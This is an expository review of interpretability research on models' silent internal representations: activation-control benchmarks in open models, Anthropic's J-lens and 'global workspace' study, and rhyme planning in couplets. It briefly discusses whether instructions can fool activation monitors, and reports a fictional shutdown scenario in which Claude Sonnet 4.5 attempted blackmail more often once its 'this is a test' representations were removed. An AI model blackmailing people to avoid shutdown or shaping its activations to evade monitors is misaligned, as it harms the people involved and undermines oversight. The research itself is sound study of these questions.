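| Mistral Small | 3.1 24B: 0.382; 4 119B: 0.395 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: 0.072; 120B: 0.059 |

The team found no link between a model's score and its number of parameters. In the published scores, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.33. If anything, larger models did slightly worse, but a correlation that size among 25 models could easily be due to chance.

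In five of the seven families, a model from the newest generation scored lowest, but the pattern is less regular than it sounds. The two OLMo models differ by only 0.013, far less than the uncertainty in either score. In the Llama and GLM families, the newest models are also much larger than the best-scoring one, so the effects of age and size are hard to separate. The comparison is cleaner between Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 2 9B, which are similar in size. The newer model scored less than half as much, and their 95 per cent intervals don't overlap.

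Kowalski and colleagues suggest that training models to reason step by step might reduce this kind of control, or that control might have moved into forms that a simple projection misses. The choice of layer could also be part of the reason. They measured Temporal Control and Coverage at 90 per cent relative depth in every model, because Engage peaked between 85 and 100 per cent in 19 of the 25. If the word's representation fades before the output in newer open models, as it does in newer Claude models, a measurement at 90 per cent depth would miss control earlier in the network. Qwen 3.6 27B fits this explanation, scoring 3.27 on Engage at its best layer but only 0.25 on Temporal Control and −0.54 on Coverage. However, the choice of layer can't explain the whole decline, because 3.27 is itself among the lowest Engage scores.

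The low scores of the GPT-OSS models also call for some caution. These models write an analysis before their answer, and the researchers ran them with low reasoning effort and measured activations only on the answer. If a model dealt with the instruction in its analysis, its score would not reflect that.

The benchmark's rankings also conflict with the results of the hidden-score experiment by Baldelli and colleagues. Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B were two of the three models that showed control over a fixed sentence in that experiment, but they rank 23rd and 21st in the benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B ranks third in the benchmark but showed no control in the experiment. The two tests probably measure different abilities, since the benchmark names a concept and the experiment requires a model to respond to numerical feedback.

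### Level, timing and place

Most models could put the four intensity levels in order. Dial Rank is the Spearman correlation between the instructed levels and the projections, so it depends only on the order of the projections. If the projections for levels 1 to 4 are 1, 3, 2 and 4, Dial Rank is 0.8. It is 1 if they are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, or if they are 2, 20, 40 and 80. The average Dial Rank was at least 0.9 in 11 of the 25 models.

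The results show that a higher number usually produces a stronger representation. Kowalski and colleagues conclude that models can set a concept's strength "to a given level", but this goes further than the evidence because the prompts don't define how strong level 3 should be and the measure ignores the size of the steps. Words worked less reliably than numbers. "Think intensely" strengthened the representation in GLM 4.7 Flash, had no clear effect in Gemma 3 27B and weakened it in Mistral Small 3.1.

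The models could control timing, but only roughly. The representation was usually stronger in the part of the sentence that the prompt specified, most reliably at the end. To control for where the concept tends to appear anyway, the researchers subtracted the same comparison for a plain "think about bread" prompt. OLMo 3.1 32B had the best timing control, with a *d′* of 6.77, while Qwen 3.6 27B and both GPT-OSS models had almost none.

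When prompts gave an exact boundary, such as "starting after the fourth word", the rise or fall often came at the wrong point, early in some models and late in others.

The models couldn't control which types of word carried the concept. The effect is naturally strongest on punctuation and determiners such as "the", but telling a model to think about bread only on punctuation, or only on adjectives, did not concentrate the effect on those tokens. In many models the representation was slightly weaker on the specified tokens than elsewhere. This fits the suggestion that the concept appears wherever copying leaves room for it.

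No model could confine the concept to a particular layer. The prompts named layers in the second half of the network, where control emerges, and the best *d′* was 0.054. The architecture makes the task difficult, because later layers would have to cancel whatever the named layer added, but this can't explain a score so close to zero. The models apparently didn't even switch the concept on at the named layer and leave it on. That would have produced a higher score, because the concept would be present at layer 40 when the prompt named layer 40 but absent there when it named layer 50.

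### Growth during training and performance on harder tasks

The OLMo developers release versions of their models from different stages of training, so Kowalski and colleagues could track when control develops. Early in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns only to predict text, *S* was between about 0.09 and 0.23. It reached about 0.38 by the end of pre-training and changed little while the developers turned the models into assistants. As far as the researchers know, no stage trained the models to control their activations.

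Control therefore seems to come mostly from learning to predict text, but a general improvement in understanding prompts could explain much of the growth. The earliest listed versions copied the sentence accurately enough in only about 70 to 75 per cent of trials, compared with more than 95 per cent at the end of pre-training. These scores also lack confidence intervals because the team did not keep the raw recordings.

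Copying a sentence is easy, so the researchers also tested whether control persists during a demanding task. They gave 800 problems to Gemma 3 27B, each of which required it to differentiate a polynomial several times and factor the result. Each prompt either told the model to think about one of 30 concepts or gave no such instruction. The researchers measured control as the rise in the named concept minus the average rise in the other 29.

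Accuracy without a concept instruction fell from 96 per cent on the easiest problems to 11 per cent on the hardest, but control hardly changed. Control fell by an estimated 0.026 *d′* for each step in difficulty, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 0.043 to a gain of 0.011. Thinking about a concept didn't noticeably reduce accuracy either. A small decline remains possible, since 13 of the 30 concepts individually showed one and only two showed an increase. The model wrote its own solutions, so the words were not fixed as they were in the copying task.

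### Regulating a concept or storing a description of the task

A reader of *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* objected to the whole approach because the measured activations could partly reflect the model's stored description of its task. If a prompt says to think about bread at intensity 4, the model might store something like "auxiliary topic: bread; requested strength: 4". For "don't think about bread", it might store something like AVOID(bread), along a different direction from the one that represents bread as a topic. The projection would then be low even though the model was still keeping track of bread.

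The team replied that this was possible but within the spirit of what they wanted to measure. A model might have separate tools, such as THINK(bread) and THINK_HARD(bread), without being able to set an exact level. The reader then argued that calling this control was a stretch, since different prompts might just produce different representations of the task. The team did not see a precise difference between the two. Models respond differently to instructions about their activations than to opposite or unrelated instructions, much as they can reword their written reasoning on request. A test could also require a model to use this ability unprompted while pursuing another goal, but the team thought this would test what the model tends to do more than what it can do.

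The objection has some force because of how the researchers built the concept vectors. The vector for bread comes from a request to talk about bread, so even after they subtracted other words, it may combine the concept of bread with the fact that bread is the requested topic.

Other experiments suggest that a prohibition can leave information about a concept in the activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati told models not to mention or allude to something that the prompt described but never named, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Probes still recovered the concept, although the activations they used appear to include those on the description. With direct prohibitions, Llama-3.1-8B never used the forbidden words, but its texts were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than texts written without a prohibition. Mann and colleagues found that a forbidden word's probability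 stayed raised for longer when a model separated neutral from negative mentions of the concept more strongly. This is consistent with models using different representations for a topic and a prohibition, but it doesn't show that they do so in the copying task.

A stored description can't explain the timing results by itself. The instruction "only at the end" stays the same throughout the sentence, yet the projection rises towards the end, so something must combine the instruction with the model's progress through the sentence to change the activations. The reader's account allows for such a process, which would count as implicit control in the sense used here whether or not it involves a stored description. The objection is therefore more about what the movement represents than about whether an instruction moves the activations.

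The hidden-score experiment avoids part of the problem, because the prompt doesn't name a target for the model to store. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B showed their small effects whether or not Baldelli and colleagues described the scoring rule. That is some evidence of control without a stored description of the target, but it comes from only two models, and the shifts were less than two points on a 100-point scale.

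Delaying the instruction would be a more direct test. The prompt could be, "In your next reply, think about bread at intensity 4. For now, just write this sentence." The model would have to retain the instruction while copying the sentence, but would not need to act on it yet. If the projection rose as much as it does under an immediate instruction, storing the task would be enough to explain the benchmark's results. If the projection stayed near the baseline while a separate probe could still recover both "bread" and "4", the immediate instruction must do more than make the model store the task.

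The existing timing data could give a partial answer. A model told to think about bread only at the end has to retain that instruction through the first two thirds of the sentence. Comparing the projection in those two thirds with the baseline would show how much storage contributes. The Temporal Control score doesn't show this because it measures only the difference between the specified part and the rest.

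Even if the immediate instruction has a large effect, the extra activation might not work like an ordinary representation of bread. A researcher could test this by adding it to the activations on an unrelated prompt and checking whether words such as "butter" and "toast" become more likely. If only answers about the instruction changed, the activation would look more like a label for the task.

Under either explanation, a low reading from an activation monitor doesn't by itself show that a concept plays no part in what a model is doing.

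## Internal word representations that a model can hold and use silently

An instruction can strengthen a word's representation while a model copies a sentence, but the extra activation may have no effect there. To find out whether a silent representation has any effect, researchers have to remove or replace it and see what the model writes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey, who ran the aquariums experiment, supervised the work. The results come from Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

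### The Jacobian lens

The team first needed to find the directions in activation space that dispose a model to write particular words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has three steps:

1. Choose a layer *ℓ* and a token *t* in an ordinary piece of text. A small change to the residual stream there will alter the final-layer stream at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with a row for each number in the final vector and a column for each number in the earlier one.
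2. Average the table over all the tokens, over all the later positions *t′* they can affect, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

3. To read an activation, multiply it by this average table and apply the model's usual conversion into words:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

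Here $W_U$ is the matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the usual rescaling. Sorting the results lists the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, called its J-lens vector.

The averaging matters because an activation can affect the output in ways specific to one prompt. In a prompt about how many legs an animal has, for example, the activation for "spider" will raise the score of "8". Over a thousand unrelated passages, such effects should mostly average out, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model write "spider".

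The logit lens is the same calculation without $J_\ell$. It assumes that a middle layer stores a word along the same direction as the final layer. Suppose a two-dimensional model encodes "orange" as (1, 0) and "wall" as (0, 1) in its final layer, but the other way round in a middle layer, and later layers swap the two numbers. A middle-layer activation of (0, 3) then represents "orange", but the logit lens scores "wall" 3 and "orange" 0. The J-lens applies the swap first and gets (3, 0), which correctly scores "orange" 3 and "wall" 0.

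In Claude, the J-lens and the logit lens agree in the last several layers but differ in earlier ones. On one question with an unspoken step, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at increasing depths, while the logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah" before 58 per cent depth. Across six sets of prompts with known unspoken steps, the J-lens found more of the steps than the logit lens in every set, though only modestly more in two.

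### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough J-lens vectors can produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by combining a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. A reader of the forum post *A global workspace in language models* correctly objected that this isn't a vector space. The sum of two members may need 50 vectors, and the paper itself describes the J-space as a union of cones. The name is misleading, but the experiments don't depend on it.

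An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space closest to it. These components never accounted for more than 10 per cent of activation variance. They carried readable content only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the model's layers. In earlier layers the lens mostly gave noise, and in later layers it gave the next token.

About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but many of them are near-synonyms or belong to one topic. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any point, counting all layers, and only one or two in a single layer.

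The team also split concept vectors, built the same way as Lindsey's, into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. The copying experiments in open models measured projections onto whole concept vectors, so a large shift there could have come almost entirely from the remainder.

### Citrus fruits and silent sums

In one prompt, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the lens partway through "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first over a range of layers, and "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking" ranked first at others. In the last few layers, the top token became "edly", the next piece of the copied word.

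Another prompt asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. On the same token, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively deeper layers, though the model wrote neither number. Attention tagging can't fully explain this, because the model had to calculate both numbers. It may have done some of the calculation while reading the prompt and carried the result forward.

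Gurnee and colleagues then ran many trials with categories and sums, in Claude models of different sizes. A trial counted as a success if the target ranked first in the lens readout at any layer on any token. Without an instruction, the success rate was about zero. With an instruction to focus on the target, a substantial share of trials succeeded, and larger models tended to do better. When the target was described as irrelevant, trials succeeded much less often, though still more often than without an instruction.

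The focus instruction's effect looks less impressive when compared with other wordings. Merely mentioning the target brought it to the top of the lens in most trials, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little. Forbidding the thought ("whatever you do, do not think about X") brought the target to the top about as often as a bare mention did. Only calling the target irrelevant brought it there much less often than a bare mention. When the open-model replication of Lindsey's test tried the same wordings with concept vectors, calling the target irrelevant had no such advantage.

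The scoring rule may hide part of the difference between focusing and mentioning, because a concept that ranks first on a single token scores the same as one that ranks first on every token. An average over tokens, like the one Kowalski and colleagues used, would separate the two cases.

Holding a concept and doing a sum seem to compete. When a model did both at once, citrus words and the answer to the sum appeared at the same token only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a shuffled comparison. The answer reached the top five words somewhere in the copy in 72 per cent of trials instead of 95 per cent. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance.

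When prompts told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept still appeared in nearly every trial. In Sonnet 4.5, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model, the version before assistant training. Neither appeared when the prompt asked the model to think about the concept. The team tentatively calls this a trace of metacognition, but they haven't shown that the failure to suppress the concept causes these words to appear. The prohibition alone might cause them.

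Instructions seem to affect the J-space much more than the rest of the activations. When a prompt asked Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly moved. The same happened with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. On text that really had the property, the probe moved by three to six standard deviations. If this holds for properties such as deception, a monitor that ignores the J-space might be harder to fool with instructions, but four simple properties of text are weak evidence for that.

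### Replacing one silent word with another

All of these readings leave open whether the silent words have any effect. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another inside the activations. They measured how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

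The columns of *V* are the two J-lens vectors. Its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ recovers the two amounts *c*, and σ exchanges these amounts. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping its representation for that of "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps of this kind made the new concept's answer the most likely next token 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

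Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This is what one would expect if later layers use the animal to look up the number of legs. It also counts against the objection that the result is built into the method. J-lens vectors are directions that affect words, so the "ant" vector might simply contain a little of "6", but then both swaps should work at the same depth.

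The team also tested whether the J-space component of a concept matters more than the remainder. They built each concept's representation from average activations, without the lens, and swapped the two parts separately in Sonnet 4.5. In the naming test, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it.

| Test | Swap of the J-space component | Swap of the remainder | Swap of the remainder, with the J-space held fixed |
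|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the item: new item among the five likeliest words | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions: new answer the likeliest word | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the last column, the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their unmodified levels, which stopped later layers from writing the new concept back in. The effect of the remainder then nearly disappeared, even though the remainder makes up at least 85 per cent of each representation's variance. Most of a concept vector therefore has little influence on these answers, except through its effect on the J-space.

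### From earlier tokens to later text

A swap at every token also changes the activations just before the answer, so it can't show that the model holds a silent word from one part of the text to another. A version of Lindsey's injected-thought experiment does show this. The researchers added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", only to the user's message. Sonnet 4.5 didn't name lightning until the point in its reply where it had to say what thought it had detected. It named the injected concept in most trials.

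To find the attention heads that carry this information forward, they used the network's weights to pick the 1 per cent of heads in the relevant layers that seemed best suited to copying J-space content between tokens. Disabling those heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it. This supports the view that attention is a route by which unwritten information reaches later words.

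It doesn't quite complete the chain from an instruction to later text, because a researcher put the vector there. For the copying task, Gurnee and colleagues report only readings. They don't replace "orange" in the activations over the copied sentence and then let the model carry on writing. The naming test comes closest, because an instruction to think of a sport led to "soccer" in the lens, and a swap changed the model's answer to "rugby". But the swap included the token just before the answer, so it may have changed how the model prepared that answer more than it changed a thought held since the instruction.

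### What survives without the J-space

A model can use the same information for some tasks without depending on its J-space component. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space on the tokens of the question. When asked, the model said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still noticed a French sentence the researchers had inserted. The pattern held across eight passages.

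An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result. When the model had to continue a text with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the break. When it had to report the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token over a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was likely to write next. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model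 could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, so written text can apparently substitute in part for the silent representations.

In a smaller experiment, the model read a sentence that hinted at a country, such as one mentioning croissants and the Louvre for France, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector between 38 and 54 per cent depth had little effect when the model had to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France by mistake when it had to name another country. An internal trace of an unwanted word may therefore help a model avoid the word, so it is hard to count such a trace as a failure of control.

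Silent representations can also affect behaviour that matters for safety. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 found compromising information about an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. After the vectors for about 30 such words were removed, the model described the scenario as a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. With the vectors intact, the model usually wrote down its suspicion, so removing them may have changed its behaviour partly by changing its written reasoning.

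### The comparison with a global workspace

According to global workspace theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to many of these processes at once.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role, because a model can report what is in it, change it on instruction and use it in many kinds of reasoning. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. They also list several limits to the comparison. A transformer has no clearly separate input processors, and information passes through its layers once, whereas the brain's workspace relies on loops. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". It doesn't show how concepts relate to each other,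 and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) gives the views of outside experts whom Anthropic invited to respond. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. But they say that in people, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way, and they don't consider this fully demonstrated in Claude. Later analyses partly met the objection. When researchers blended two country names at the input, the early layers represented the mixture, while layers from about 38 per cent depth onward represented one country or the other.

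In the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the J-space trivial and unfalsifiable as a theory of consciousness. He argues that the team dropped most of the requirements for a workspace and kept mainly those that naturally accompany the ability to report. He adds that the logit lens already captures much of the structure and that the team drew the boundaries between layers after the fact.

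The paper concedes the last two points, although swaps along J-lens vectors changed answers substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens directions. The triviality objection is a fair criticism of the label, but less so of the experiments. A direction chosen for its effect on words is bound to influence what a model reports, but that doesn't guarantee that it will also change the reasoning before an answer or leave the language of a Spanish passage unchanged.

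### Evidence from open models

The copying tests in Llama, Qwen and other open models support the simplest finding, that an instruction can strengthen the internal representation of a word the model doesn't write. However, these tests didn't use the J-lens.

The lens also works in other models. In the external commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings in an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example in an open model and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the lens and its experiments, covers Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion.

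The success rates for swaps, the effects of removing the J-space, and the focus and ignore results all come from Claude, whose activations outsiders can't examine. These results may not carry over to much smaller models. Swaps already worked less often in Haiku 4.5 than in larger Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space changes with size. They have released their code and prompts, so other researchers can run the same tests on open models.

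## Words chosen before they are written

Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's answers by swapping unwritten words in its activations, but most of their swaps also covered the tokens just before the answer. Rhyming poetry allows a test over a longer distance, because the last word of a line has to match a sound from the line before. If a model picks that word before it begins the line, the activation for it should affect the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

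### A couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looked for such an activation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

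The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and finding a rhyme only at the end. To check, they trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs using units that are inactive most of the time. Each unit, or feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or a particular rhyme. The researchers used the transcoder's 30 million features to draw a graph of which features had increased the activity of which others as the model produced its output.

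The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" were active on the word "it", and they activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline. Both candidates were therefore present before the model wrote any of the second line.

A graph of the imitation can be wrong about the original network, so the team tested the result by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features on the newline, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), a later study of open models, gives the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The team could also make the model write an unrelated word, "green", by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green". They tried this on each token in turn, and it affected the final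 word only when done on the newline.

The planned word also affected the middle of the line. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features increased the activity of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison, because a line ending in "habit" needs different words before it.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" and had the model rewrite the last line. The model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem originally ended with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, inserting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", so the idea shaped the line even though the word itself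 never appeared.

The first of these lines had to rhyme with "light", but neither "green" nor "rabbit" does. The insertions were strong enough to override the rhyme, so they show what effect a representation on the newline can have, rather than how much effect it normally has. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about normal behaviour, because the network had produced that representation itself while reading the prompt.

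It is less certain how often Haiku writes this way. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder has no feature for some words. They also say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes. As with the other Claude results, outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

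### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn the rabbit example into a definition. A model plans for a word if it has an internal representation of that word that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write the word at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

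They illustrate the difference between forward and backward planning with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", which would be forward planning. Backward planning would require the representation to also influence the words leading up to "Austin". It probably doesn't here, because "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called.

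Other researchers use nearly the same test. Maar and colleagues also require both forward and backward planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that a model encode the future token and that this encoding influence the tokens before it.

A probe can't establish either condition, because it shows only that a future word can be predicted from the activations. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning.

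*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) uses probes of this kind. It reports that a model's activations on a prompt predict features of the coming answer, such as its structure or which character a story will include. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the predictions were better for larger models, but size didn't explain differences between families.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these tests and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked them to add one sentence introducing a new animal. Probes on the prompt's last token predicted which of the four most common animals would appear. The probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama-3-8B and close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

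The researchers then paired prompts that had led to different animals, and copied the last token's activations at every layer from the first prompt into the second. If the probes had found a plan, the animal from the first prompt should have replaced the animal from the second. This happened in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

The failure shows that the activations the probe read had little control over the word it predicted. Information on earlier tokens of the prompt, which the intervention left unchanged, could already have determined the choice of animal. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the models planned backwards, since the words before the animal were seldom specific to it. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many other animals.

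### Changing the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a steering vector, which takes little enough compute to use on many models. They tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 series, including versions with and without instruction tuning.

Their data consisted of first lines ending in one of ten rhymes, with 85 lines per rhyme for building the vectors and 20 for testing. To change a poem's rhyme from *-ing* to *-ight*, for example, they calculated

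$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average activation at the end of the first line, at one layer. They added *s* to the activation of a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and let the model write the second line. They repeated this 50 times for each test line.

Steered models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered models produced the original one. Only the models weakest at rhyming, such as the untuned versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, did substantially worse under steering. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally rhymed better and showed more signs of planning.

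Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Given a first line about a bird's wing, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a rhyme in *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

A line can differ without its earlier words leading up to the last one, so the researchers ran another test. They deleted the last word of each second line and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. If the rest of the line had been written to lead up to a particular rhyme, the model should often produce that rhyme again. All the models did so more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for unsteered ones.

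Topic could account for part of this result. A first line about a wing invites a second line about birds, which could end in "sing" because of its subject. Steering partly answers this objection because it changes the target rhyme while the topic of the first line stays the same. But lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" share a subject as well as a sound, so the steering vector may contain some of both. The researchers reduced this risk by rewriting sets of lines in which one final word was too common.

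They conclude that planning is universal in the models they tested, from 1 billion parameters up. That conclusion depends on what the steering vector changes. Steering worked in every model when applied to the last word of the first line, typically in lower layers, where an activation mostly encodes the word the model has just read. Changing the activation on "wing" may therefore be much like editing the visible word so that it ends in *-ight*. A model could then look back at that word whenever it needed the rhyme, without storing a choice of its own before the second line began.

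Steering at the newline avoids this problem because a line break has no sound to edit. It had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. These two models match Haiku most closely, and their results are the best evidence in open models that an unwritten representation guides a line.

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that read from the last word and the newline of the first line throughout the second line, but affect the output mainly towards the end of the second line. For four couplets, the researchers ran the model without steering and replaced only these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. This recovered 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the scores of the competing next tokens.

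Even in these models, the plan is less specific than a single word like "rabbit". When the researchers tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they could change the word's probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. These figures are rough because they come from one opening line. Still, smaller models may select a sound well before they select a word.

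### A signal on the newline that most models ignore

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes and interventions on the same couplets. They used models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 series, and trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. This word came an average of eight tokens after the newline.

In the largest model of each series, a probe on the newline did clearly better than a probe on the first token of the second line. The gap generally grew with size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion, while in Qwen3 and Llama 3 it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion. On their own, these results would suggest that large models in all three series choose their rhymes at the line break.

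Ma and Rui then replaced the activation on the newline, one layer at a time, with the activation from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the second line adopted the other poem's rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts (95 per cent interval: 48 to 78 per cent). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it hardly ever did, but replacing the activation on the last word of the first line worked well at every layer.

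The newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore contains information about the rhyme that has almost no effect on the next line. Ma and Rui suggest that attention may copy the rhyme there without any later computation using it. To produce the rhyme, these models use the word already in the text.

In Gemma 3 27B, changing the last word's activation changes the rhyme until about layer 30. After that, the last word loses most of its influence on the rhyme to the newline. No single attention head had a measurable effect on this transfer, but five heads in layers 28 and 30 together accounted for most of it. To isolate their effect, the researchers changed only the last word's activation, recorded what the five heads then added to the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared in 57 per cent of attempts, nearly as many as when they replaced the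 newline's whole activation.

The newline isn't the only source of the rhyme in this model, however. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to different tokens and found that Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when it could attend to either the newline or the last word, but failed when it could attend to neither. The last word seems to serve as a backup when the newline is unavailable.

These interventions covered only five pairs of prompts and tested only the rhyme. At the best layer, their success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across the pairs. The evidence that Gemma 3 27B prepares for the rhyme in the words before it comes from Maar and colleagues.

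### Looking back for the rhyme in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders. At each layer, the transcoder converts the MLP's input $h$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and uses the list to approximate the MLP's output $m$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{m} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

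To suppress or strengthen a feature, a researcher changes its entry in $z$ to get $z'$, and adds $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the MLP's real output. For example, if a feature has an activation of 4 and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is (0.5, −1), switching it off adds −4 × (0.5, −1) = (−2, 4).

In the larger Qwen3 models, the features mostly indicated improvisation. The rhyme had little influence on how the model began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that recognise the closing words of a line of poetry became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which carried over its rhyming sound. Strengthening these features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words sooner than usual.

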